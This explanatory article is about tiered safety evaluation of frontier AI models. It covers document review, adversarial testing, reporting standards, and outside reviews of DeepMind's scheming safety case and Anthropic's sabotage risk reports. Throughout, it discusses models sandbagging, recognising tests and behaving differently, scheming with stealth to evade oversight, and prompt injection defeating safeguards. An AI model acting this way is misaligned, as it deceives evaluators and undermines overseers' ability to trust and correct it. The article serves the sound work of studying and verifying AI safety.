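# Tiered evaluation of AI systems: when a review of documents is enough and when testing is needed

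## How a tiered evaluation works

A tiered evaluation assesses an AI system in stages. The evaluator starts with evidence that takes few resources to gather and moves to more demanding evidence only while the question remains unanswered. Each stage, or tier, has its own evidence, resource needs and possible outcomes. The least demanding tier is often a document review, in which an assessor reads what people have written about the system, including reports of earlier tests, without running it. The most demanding is full adversarial testing, in which skilled people or programs run the system and try to bring out dangerous abilities, bad behaviour or safeguard failures. Escalation is the decision to move a case from one tier to a deeper one.

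Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, developed by companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies test their own models and sometimes invite outsiders to check the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of frontier developers, covers outside checks ranging from document review to hands-on testing. No professional standard sets the order of the steps. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the field had no standard for a rigorous audit of any kind. The procedure below is therefore a simplified description of what developers and evaluators now arrange case by case.

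### One claim, from statement to verdict

In the following invented example, a company sells a chatbot to banks and claims, "This customer-service model gives no meaningful help with cyberattacks."

The evaluator first needs a claim precise enough that evidence could show it to be false. For example, "meaningful help" might mean more help than a beginner could get from a search engine in the same time. The claim also has to specify the version of the model, the tools the model can use, and whether the claim holds with the safeguards switched off. Developers often skip this step. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies do not normally make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify or falsify. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where the science is young, but a vague claim about cyberattacks causes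 the same problem. The reviewer has to write out the claim precisely and get the developer to agree to it before checking can start.

It also helps to assess each claim separately, because a report can be right on one point and doubtful on another. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

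Once the claim is fixed, the reviewer collects the documents and checks whether the tests measured the right ability. For example, the chatbot company may have used "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable computer to find a hidden string. The Frontier Model Forum gives this as a case for reviewers to probe, since such exercises may measure puzzle-solving more than real attack skill. The reviewer also checks whether the conclusion follows from the results, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. The reviewer sends questions to the developer and adds the answers to the file. The review then has three possible outcomes.

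A claim is "cleared" when the evidence meets the sufficiency standard, the rule for deciding when there is enough evidence to stop. The reviewer of the chatbot might clear the claim if an outside team had spent four weeks attacking the exact version on sale, with its safeguards off, and the team's logs matched the company's summary.

"Rejected" means that the file is enough to show that the claim is false, without a new test. For example, a log might show that a tester posing as the bank's network administrator obtained working attack code. The company can fix the model or narrow the claim, and then resubmit it.

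The reviewer chooses "escalate" when the file supports neither verdict. For example, the company's testers may have reported a low score after trying each exercise once, with the safeguards on, using a version two updates old. The score might be low because the model lacks the ability, because elicitation (the effort to bring out the most a model can do by prompting, tools or further training) was poor, or because the model was sandbagging (performing below its ability). The reviewer passes on the case with the defeater, a specific doubt that would break a step in the safety argument if it were true, so that the next team knows what to investigate.

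Before moving to the most expensive test, that team can rerun some of the company's exercises with the same prompts and scoring. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors who do this usually pick results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold. If the doubt remains, computer security specialists carry out full adversarial testing, spending days or weeks trying to get the chatbot to help with an attack by any method a criminal might use.

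Some doubts concern the company more than the chatbot, such as whether managers saw a bad result before launch. For these doubts, the deeper tier gives evaluators direct access to staff and internal systems. The fullest form is embedded assessment, in which outsiders have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic began such an arrangement in October 2026, when it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

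At the deepest tier, the evaluators can no longer escalate a claim. They clear it, reject it or report that they could not settle it. If they could not settle it, somebody must decide about the launch without an answer. A clearance is also not permanent. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing models and the software around them. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds. If the bank later lets its chatbot run code, the old clearance should lapse.

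### What lies in the file

The reviewer's file can hold a good many kinds of paper. These are the main ones:

| Document | Usual author | Contents | Usual readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Developer | A model's abilities, tests and safeguards | Anyone |
| Safety case | Developer | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use | Reviewers, sometimes the public |
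| Risk report | Developer | How much risk a model poses, and why | The public, often with redactions; chosen reviewers in full |
| Test logs | The developer's testers or outside evaluators | Prompts, settings, answers and scores | Mostly insiders |
| Incident reports | Developer, sometimes outside investigators | What went wrong, in testing or in use | Varies |
| Governance records | Managers and boards | Who approved a release, and on what evidence | Insiders, and auditors with access |

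The developer writes most of this file and wants a clearance, so the reviewer has reason to ask what was left out, even if everything in the file is true. System cards can include little detail on how the developer reached its results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Brundage and colleagues add that readers can rarely tell from public information the precise conditions of a test, whether its result generalises, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. For example, the public card for the bank's chatbot might give a refusal rate of 98% for hacking requests. Only the non-public logs would show which requests the testers made, how often they rephrased them, and what the model answered in the other 2%.

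Companies have reasons to keep part of the file private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company's solution is to show the material to outside evaluators, who then publish their reasoning and conclusions.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports illustrate what such a private file adds. In a 2025 pilot, METR received existing internal materials and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. For a later review, the file included five passages Anthropic had cut from the public report, a draft of the company's internal review, and replies to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

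The public may still see little of the evidence behind an outside evaluator's conclusions. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. People who read only the published version therefore have to trust METR for much of the assessment.

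More documents do not always make a review better. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. His remark suggests that a document review works poorly if reviewers can only read, and that they need at least a way to ask questions and someone at the company who has to answer them.

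### Document review, benchmarks and inspections of procedure

People use the phrase "a first check" for three activities that produce different evidence. One of them, document review, generates no new data about the system. An expert can find a badly designed test, or a conclusion that goes beyond the data, without any computing power. But the review relies on tests that somebody else ran, so any errors in those tests can make its conclusions wrong too. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that a review of methods cannot catch implementation errors or problems that emerge only while a test is running.

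Automated benchmarks run the system. An evaluator could put a few hundred standard hacking questions to the bank's chatbot overnight and have a new score by morning, which a document review cannot produce. But the score covers only the questions in the set. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to ensure that results mean much outside the specific settings of a test. Benchmarks also involve no attempt to outwit the model, so they are very different from adversarial testing, although both run the system.

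An inspection of procedures examines the company. The inspector asks whether the bank's supplier tests every update, who can block a release, and whether anyone has used that power. Illinois took this approach in July 2026 with a law that requires audits of whether AI companies keep their own promises. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, Irwin (2026) calls this a fairly light requirement. Inspectors also read documents, which causes much of the confusion between inspections and document reviews. A company can follow its procedures exactly and still release a chatbot that helps criminals, if those procedures call for weak tests. Brundage and colleagues argue that testing a model in isolation cannot settle every safety claim either, because a model can cause harm inside a company that never releases it.

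The word "tier" also causes confusion. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three levels: some conduct narrow reviews and need permission to publish, a middle group receives more information and may publish freely, and METR has access close to an employee's. These levels describe access and publication rights, whereas the levels in a tiered evaluation are steps that a case moves up when a reviewer has doubts. The "AI Assurance Levels" that Brundage and colleagues propose grade how much confidence an audit can support.

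### Why evaluators work in tiers

A tiered evaluation begins with a document review mainly because testers are scarce and tests are slow. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, told NPR that he estimates the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Irwin found in November 2026 that there were not enough people with the right skills to staff a demanding audit regime. The shortage looks even worse if, as Chiodo wants, an audit team has to match the development team role for role.

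Many of the people who qualify have ties to the companies they would judge. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing groups are too close to the top developers. Excluding everyone with such ties would make the small pool of qualified people even smaller.

Time is just as scarce. NPR found that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before release but received four. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit the time it had.

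Demand for independent evaluation is growing. In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws, one setting standards for independent verification organisations and one creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, and six large AI companies pledged at the White House to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on November 16, though Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

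A Massachusetts bill, still in conference in the state legislature when Irwin wrote, would go further than any of these. It would require yearly compliance audits and, roughly every four months, an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks. If evaluating one model in one field of risk took twenty business days, the figure in the evaluators' standard, three evaluations a year would take one team about sixty working days, close to a quarter of its working year.

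METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). This money can buy computing power fairly soon, but experienced evaluators take longer to train, so for some years the practical choice will probably be which systems get the deep tests.

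A document review helps with that choice. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that targeted confirmation of the developer's own work may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, while a model near or past one might also need outsiders to apply their own methods. Reading first also improves the later test. A team that already knows the chatbot company never tried requests in other languages can start there instead of spending its four days repeating what the company did properly.

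### False clearance and needless escalation

A false clearance is a decision that a safety claim holds when it does not. In the invented case the reviewer accepts the low hacking score, the bank puts the chatbot online, and a criminal discovers that it writes attack code for anyone who claims to be an administrator. A needless escalation is the opposite error: the chatbot was harmless, the file was good enough to show it, and security specialists spent four weeks confirming the fact. (A reviewer can also reject a true claim, but the developer then has every reason to ask for a test, so the cost is much the same as that of a needless escalation.)

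A false clearance harms strangers, possibly long afterwards and without their learning why. A needless escalation immediately burdens the developer with delay and fees, and the developer will complain. Because needless escalation is the more visible error, an evaluator who depends on the developer's goodwill may work too hard to avoid it. Yet escalating every system is no remedy while testers are scarce. If specialists spend four weeks testing a harmless chatbot, they cannot examine a more dangerous system during that time, and someone may clear that system from its documents alone because nobody is available to test it.

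The design of the first tier depends on what documents can settle, when a reviewer must escalate, and what justifies stopping. Documents can settle a claim only if they would look different if the claim were false. The rule for escalating has to account for how common dangerous systems are and how often reviewers miss them. A reviewer's confidence in a verdict is a good reason to stop only if past verdicts given with the same confidence have usually proved right.

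## Which safety claims a document review can settle

Whether documents can settle a safety claim depends on what would make the claim true. Some claims concern paperwork or how people built the system, while others concern how it would behave in situations that may never have come up. The table sorts common claims into six kinds, with the bank's chatbot as the example.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would make it true |
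|---|---|---|
| Record | "We have a written plan for security incidents." | The document exists |
| Compliance | "Our staff test every update before release." | People did what the procedure requires |
| Design | "The chatbot has no network access," or "This update barely changes a model that outsiders have already tested." | A fact about how the developer built the system |
| Ability | "The chatbot cannot write working attack code." | The system fails at the task however hard a skilled user tries |
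| Disposition | "The chatbot does not deceive the bank's staff." | The system behaves well even when nobody is watching |
| Safeguard | "Criminals cannot get round the chatbot's refusals." | The safeguards hold, even against attacks that nobody has tried yet |

### From paperwork to behaviour

A reviewer can settle a record claim by asking for the record, assuming it is genuine. Not finding the record in public is weaker evidence, because the company may keep it private. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, only four of 30 prominent AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had a system card of their own, and the researchers could establish this without testing the agents.

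Documents can usually settle a compliance claim too, if the records were made at the time and could not easily have been altered later. Dated logs, sign-offs and version numbers let a reviewer check that the tests took place before the launch and on the right model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers, covers whether their final safety evaluations used the version they released. A log the company wrote after a complaint would be much weaker evidence.

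Design claims are harder to settle from documents. Engineering diagrams and configuration files can show that the chatbot has no network access, but only if the running system matches them. Isolation has sometimes failed, so the reviewer also needs a recent record that someone checked the live system.

The claim that a model has barely changed combines a fact about training with a prediction that small alterations have small effects. Developers usually support the prediction with tests. For its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested the new model and its previous production model on requests for disallowed content, and found no statistically significant difference in most categories. It also warned that scores from older system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because graders, data and policies change. A reviewer therefore cannot show that a model is unchanged by comparing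 two system cards. Both models have to be given the same test, and even that can miss a change. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model from Meta, warns that high-quality tools may mask differences in how well models perform without them.

For a claim about what a model can do, the file is only as reliable as the tests it reports. The reviewer has to assume that the testers got as much out of the model as a determined user could. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the failure to elicit a system's full capabilities among the field's difficulties. Refusals are one simple cause. SecureBio found that two models, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its biology tests. If a model knows 80% of the answers but refuses 60% of the questions, its raw score may be only 32%, and a reader who does not know about the refusals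 will think the model is weak.

A few claims about what a system cannot do follow from its design. For example, a spam filter that can only output "spam" or "not spam" cannot write attack code, so this claim needs no testing. General-purpose models can output any text, so their abilities cannot be ruled out this way.

A claim about a model's disposition also assumes that the model behaved in the tests as it would elsewhere. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A clean test record could therefore come from a well-behaved model or from one that recognised the tests.

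The strength of a claim that a safeguard works depends on how hard the testers attacked it. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) draws on a Google DeepMind report about prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The report showed that testers can gain false confidence if they reuse old attacks without adapting them to the new defence. A safeguard that stops many known attacks might still fail against one written specifically to defeat it.

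Evidence on safeguards also goes out of date. While SecureBio was finishing *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals on the study's set of dangerous biology questions rose by almost 30% within three months. Later changes could also loosen the safeguards.

### Why a claim is easier to defeat than to establish

The last three kinds of claim give rise to an asymmetry. A file can defeat a claim about ability, disposition or safeguards through its own gaps or contradictions, but it can establish such a claim only by reporting somebody's tests. The argument has four premises:

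1. These claims concern what a system would do across a vast range of requests, including requests that nobody has made.
2. Reading about a system produces no new observations of it.
3. A statement about the system's behaviour therefore carries weight only if it goes back to somebody who observed that behaviour, or to a design fact that rules the behaviour out.
4. A safety argument fails if a step that it depends on fails, and a reader can often spot a bad step without running anything.

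In the fourth premise, "defeat" can mean two things. Sometimes the file contains evidence that the claim is false. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at the Norwegian research institute Simula reviewed Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without testing either model. Beneath a reassuring headline in the card, the reviewers found a result from the UK's AI safety institute showing that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks (*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). If a developer claimed that such a model was at least as trustworthy as its predecessors, a reviewer could reject the claim from the file alone.

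More often, the reviewer finds only that the evidence does not support the claim. If the chatbot company forgot to record which version it tested, its argument fails, but the chatbot may still be harmless. The reviewer should therefore escalate the claim rather than reject it.

A safety argument can also have several independent lines of support. Suppose the bank's supplier argues both that the chatbot cannot write attack code and that a separate filter would block the code if it did. A flaw in the ability tests would weaken the first argument but not the second, so the reviewer would still have to judge whether the filter is enough by itself.

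### When reading a test report is as good as repeating the test

This asymmetry does not mean that a reviewer must run the tests again. A test result is the same evidence about the chatbot no matter who reads it. If a capable team attacked the chatbot for four weeks and recorded everything, a second team that repeated the same attacks would mainly learn whether the first team had recorded the results correctly. The second team would also repeat any flaw in the design of the tests, which a careful reader might have noticed without running them.

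This reply is right when the report is detailed enough to expose a flaw, the version tested is the version in use, and the testers tried at least as hard as a real attacker would. The reader also needs reason to trust the testers. SecureBio does not allow developers to train on its tests, publishes its own report alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate, and issues corrections if it finds errors or changes its opinion. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* compares the model's scores with those of PhD-level experts, and SecureBio's scientists also examined a variant of the model without its usual safeguards. A reviewer with a report like this would probably learn little from asking the same questions again.

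There is little evidence on how often a second set of results agrees with the first. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 public results. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Of the pairs with scores from more than one party, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Of the 181 groups in which different organisations had reported the same measure, 94 (51.9%) exceeded the threshold.

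The two percentages have different bases, so neither is a general error rate for test reports. The researchers also used one threshold and did not allow for chance variation between runs. Different settings can change a score without anyone making a mistake. Still, disagreement in half of those groups justifies a rerun when a decision depends on one score from one party, especially if the score is close to a danger threshold.

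Reading a good report can replace repeating a test, but not running a harder or different one. If the chatbot's testers never tried requests in other languages, a reviewer cannot tell from even perfect logs how the chatbot behaves in Portuguese.

### Would the file look different if the system were unsafe?

A reviewer can judge how well a file supports a safety claim by imagining two companies, one with a safe chatbot and one with a dangerous chatbot. Both honestly believe their chatbot is safe. The reviewer then considers what file each company would have produced. If the two files would look much the same, the file under review is poor evidence of safety, however long it is. If the dangerous chatbot would probably have failed some of the tests, a file with no failures is some evidence of safety.

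A file might state that experts examined the chatbot and found no serious problems. A company with a dangerous chatbot could write that as easily as a company with a safe one if the experts had only an afternoon and no access to the version without safeguards. Suppose instead that the testers were first given a chatbot secretly trained to help criminals, caught it within a day, and then spent four weeks on the real chatbot and found nothing. That result is much harder to obtain for a dangerous chatbot, because the testers have shown that they can recognise one.

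An online critic objected to the system card for Claude 4, which Anthropic published in May 2025. As the critic understood the process, Anthropic ran the same tests on many versions of the model during training, used the results to guide further training, and released a version once it passed enough of the tests. Such a process guarantees that the released model passes. But a model that recognised the tests and hid its aims would also pass, and so would one that had learned to behave well only in the tested situations. The critic did not think Claude 4 was deceptive, but found little in the card to rule it out. The critic suspected that a company that had released a deceptive model by mistake would have published much the same document.

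Anthropic staff who worked on the assessment disputed the description. They said they had not trained the model to pass a fixed set of alignment tests, and had put less weight on tests whose results had fed into training. One of them argued that a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up at some point in its development, and that the team had examined earlier versions without seeing the signs they would expect. This answers the objection directly, because it identifies evidence that an unsafe model would have left. But outside readers would need to see the results from those earlier versions to judge how strong the argument is, and the card omits much of the team's evidence.

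Another reply was that nobody had meant the alignment assessment to be a safety case, and that the case for release rested on the model being too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it tried its hardest. This replaces a claim about the model's disposition with one about its ability, which is easier to test but holds only if the model was not sandbagging. The same member of staff thought that Claude 4 lacked the skill to sandbag without leaving signs, but wished that the team had investigated and documented the question better. For later models, the staff member suggested training the model directly on the kind of dangerous task being tested. A model that was hiding the ability would probably improve after such training, so if the file shows that the model still fails, it probably lacks the ability.

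Both sides agreed that these methods would not catch every problem in a future model that could deceive its testers. Adding more results of the same type to the system card would not help much with such a model.

### What a test report must contain

A reader can apply the likelihood test only if the report describes what the testers did. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. They drew on feedback from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

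| Group | What the report must include | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The ability tested, the danger it bears on, the scores that would count for or against it, and a sample question | A score alone says little about risk |
| Construction and grading | The number and format of questions, who wrote the answers, and how graders worked | Multiple-choice questions may be easier, and a faulty answer key distorts scores |
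| Elicitation | The exact version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and computing limits | A low score may reflect a weak attempt |
| Performance | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | A small difference may be chance |
| Baseline | Human experts' scores, or another comparison with reasons | A score of 60% could be poor or better than an expert's |
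| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, the time available for review, and any disagreements | Readers can see whether any result could have counted against the model |

A sample passage in STREAM shows how a threshold can make a result informative. In this invented example, university-educated novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test. The developer announces in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert ability. Because the test is easier than real laboratory work, a score above 60% would be only weak evidence that the model has that ability, and would call for more testing.

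McCaslin and colleagues let a developer withhold details that could help an attacker, as long as the developer shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party confirms what it saw.

STREAM grades only how well a test is reported. A report of a badly flawed test could meet every criterion if it gave readers enough information to see the flaws. The standard also covers only sets of questions and tasks that testers score in a fixed way. Reports on full adversarial testing, and on studies of how much a model helps human volunteers, need details beyond STREAM's criteria.

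McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies all 28 criteria. That rule is probably too strict for deciding whether to escalate to testing. A reader can judge the model's current score without a forecast of its future performance, which is one of the criteria, but often cannot judge it without an account of the prompts and safeguards.

### How often reports meet the standard

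Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three of the most detailed model reports of spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in their tally, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any. None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a description of concrete results that would have overturned its conclusions. These are among the details a reader most needs for the likelihood test.

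The reports also varied from test to test. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one laboratory test, but only 8 of 22 for another. The best results for any single test were 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

The Gemini report compared the model's scores with those of earlier Gemini models but left out human scores, which made the model look less capable than it was. Reed and colleagues added the human scores and found that the model had outperformed human experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, though the humans had taken a harder version of one test.

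The format of a test can hide progress. In the o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, where they had to choose a single correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended format, which requires picking out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. But a reviewer who concluded from the original scores that o3 had barely improved on o1 would have been wrong.

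Three reports on one type of risk are a small sample, and the researchers who graded them had helped to write STREAM. The reports also came out before the standard did. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. A later example is the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Its biological section gives the number of full runs for each automated benchmark (three), the output limit for each call to the model (65,536 tokens, or pieces of text) and the level of reasoning effort. For some tests, the developers also classified refusals separately from wrong answers, so a reader can check whether refusals caused a low score.

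In a wider collection of results, Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need to rerun the test. The limit on the length of the model's answers was missing from 95.6%, and the setting that controls randomness was missing from 93.9%. For 180 pairings that both a developer and an outside party had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outside parties' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. These figures cover public results of all kinds, many of them from leaderboards, and a developer may keep the missing settings in its private files. A reviewer who has only public documents will therefore usually have to ask for more.

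If the developer will not supply the missing evidence, the reviewer can narrow the claim to what the available evidence supports. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose such a rule for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. If nobody outside can examine the evidence for a result, even in confidence, authors may mention the result as context but may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold. Under this rule, the chatbot company's claim of "no meaningful help with cyberattacks" would be narrowed to "the chatbot scored poorly in the company's own exercises." The reviewer could accept the narrower claim and still escalate the original one.

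## What document reviews of frontier models have found

Reviews of frontier developers' safety documents differ mainly in how much the developer took part. One team worked from a public paper about Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and had very little contact with the company. Evaluators of Anthropic's models read private material and questioned the company for weeks. A group of risk-management researchers graded twelve companies' published safety policies from the text alone. None of these reviewers ran tests specifically for the review, so their results give some idea of what reviewers can learn from documents and developers' answers.

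### Taking a safety case apart

In 2025 DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that to do this a model would need both stealth equal to the most skilled humans' and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and the circumstances it is running in. DeepMind tested the model on tasks that stood in for these abilities and concluded that it fell short. If severe harm requires both abilities, showing that the model lacks one is enough.

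In April 2026, an outside team published its review of this case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that no one's first impressions would influence the others.

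The reviewers then examined the scope of the case. DeepMind's main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm in its deployment even if it was misaligned, meaning it had goals its developers did not want. The reviewers could not find a definition of "severe harm", so they wrote their own: more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether "the model" included the tools and long-term memory it might use. "Internal deployment" could mean use inside DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the case when it released Gemini or had published it as research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, the harsher reading.

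The reviewers then worked out their own risk pathways, the routes by which an internally used model could cause severe harm. The model might do the damage itself, or weaken the company's safeguards in a way that a later model exploits. The reviewers used these pathways to decide how strict to be, since a system with plausible routes to severe harm needs stronger evidence, and to check whether any route did not require the two abilities in DeepMind's argument. They concluded that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm without any misalignment.

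To find defeaters, two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, questioned every step, and then criticised each other's work. They attached the defeaters to a diagram of the argument to show which conclusion each one threatened. One of the most serious defeaters concerned the premise that severe harm requires expert stealth. DeepMind had argued by analogy that, because ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, an AI under comparable oversight would need comparable skill. The reviewers looked for worked examples or formal threat modelling behind the analogy and found none.

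The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither event involved stealth, but both were accidents, and Knight's loss is less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike is the better example, because if an honest mistake can get past ordinary checks and do that much damage, a deliberate change that looks like a mistake might do the same. DeepMind could reply that its checks are tighter, but it would have to describe them, and the reviewers found no adequate description in its safety case.

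### Why the broader claims had only weak support

The reviewers also assessed DeepMind's test results with a likelihood test. They considered how well the tasks represented the ability being tested, how clearly the model had failed them, and how far the failure would carry over to real use. They judged the results to be "moderate" support for the claim that Gemini did not robustly show expert stealth on DeepMind's tasks, and only "weak" support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness.

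The same test results can support a narrow claim more strongly than a broad one, as an invented example shows. The narrow claim is that a model lacks expert stealth on the tested tasks. Suppose a model without that ability fails the tests 90% of the time, while a model with it fails 30% of the time. A failure is then three times as likely if the narrow claim is true, and a reader who began at even odds would become 75% confident of it. The broad claim is that the model would not be stealthy in real use, where it has better tools and weeks of accumulated context. A model that would be stealthy in real use, but might hide its ability in a test, could fail the same tests 60% of the time. A failure is then only 1.5 times as likely if the broad claim is true, and the same reader would become 60% confident of it.

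Barrett and colleagues published no figures of this kind because the inputs would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two reviewers who did the weighing found that it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but they did not find its outputs directly useful.

Three problems weakened the inference from the tests to deployment. The situational-awareness tests covered a narrow range of behaviour, the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested, and DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. These problems also make it less helpful that only one of the two abilities has to be disproved. A model that deliberately failed the stealth tests could deliberately fail the awareness tests too, so both lines of evidence could be wrong for the same reason.

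The reviewers then built three counter-cases, which are structured arguments, with their own evidence, that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. A counter-case goes further than a list of defeaters because it shows how separate doubts combine. In the first, the reviewers argued that DeepMind relied on the tests more than they justified. In the second, they challenged the comparison between AI systems and employees, since AI systems work faster, can produce more than people can check, and may all fail in the same way at once. In the third, they argued that even good tests of a model are insufficient without evidence about the organisation that builds and runs it, as is normal in aviation and nuclear power.

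That last argument is the most demanding, because anyone who accepts it can never clear a high-stakes deployment from model tests alone. The reviewers chose a strict method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped to develop. It aims for enough confidence that no credible doubt could overturn the conclusion. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias towards its own case. This approach is good at finding gaps, but does not measure how much risk is left. The review therefore gives strong reasons to doubt DeepMind's argument, but very little information about whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

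After their first reading, the reviewers already thought the case was incomplete. They later wrote that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected it quickly and asked for the missing risk analysis and system description before spending more time on it. This would have sent the argument back for repair without finding that the claim was false. Instead, they spent part of their four person-months reconstructing what they had not been given.

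An early screening could therefore save a lot of labour, because a reader can notice in less than three months that a company has not defined the harm it promises to avoid. But the early doubts were "immediately evident" only when the team pooled its notes, and members with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more of them. The team also left some good early doubts undeveloped, such as the point that a model needs no stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively. A screening by one inexperienced reader would probably miss much of what this group found.

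### When the developer answers questions

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports included the back-and-forth that the DeepMind reviewers lacked. One of them, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had concluded that these models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR agreed after a review that ran from August 20 to late October.

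METR saw private drafts, sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the internal evidence behind the decision that Opus 4 had not reached a higher danger level. It also gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. Anthropic had to say, for example, whether it had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability, and whether anyone had seen the model sandbag during training.

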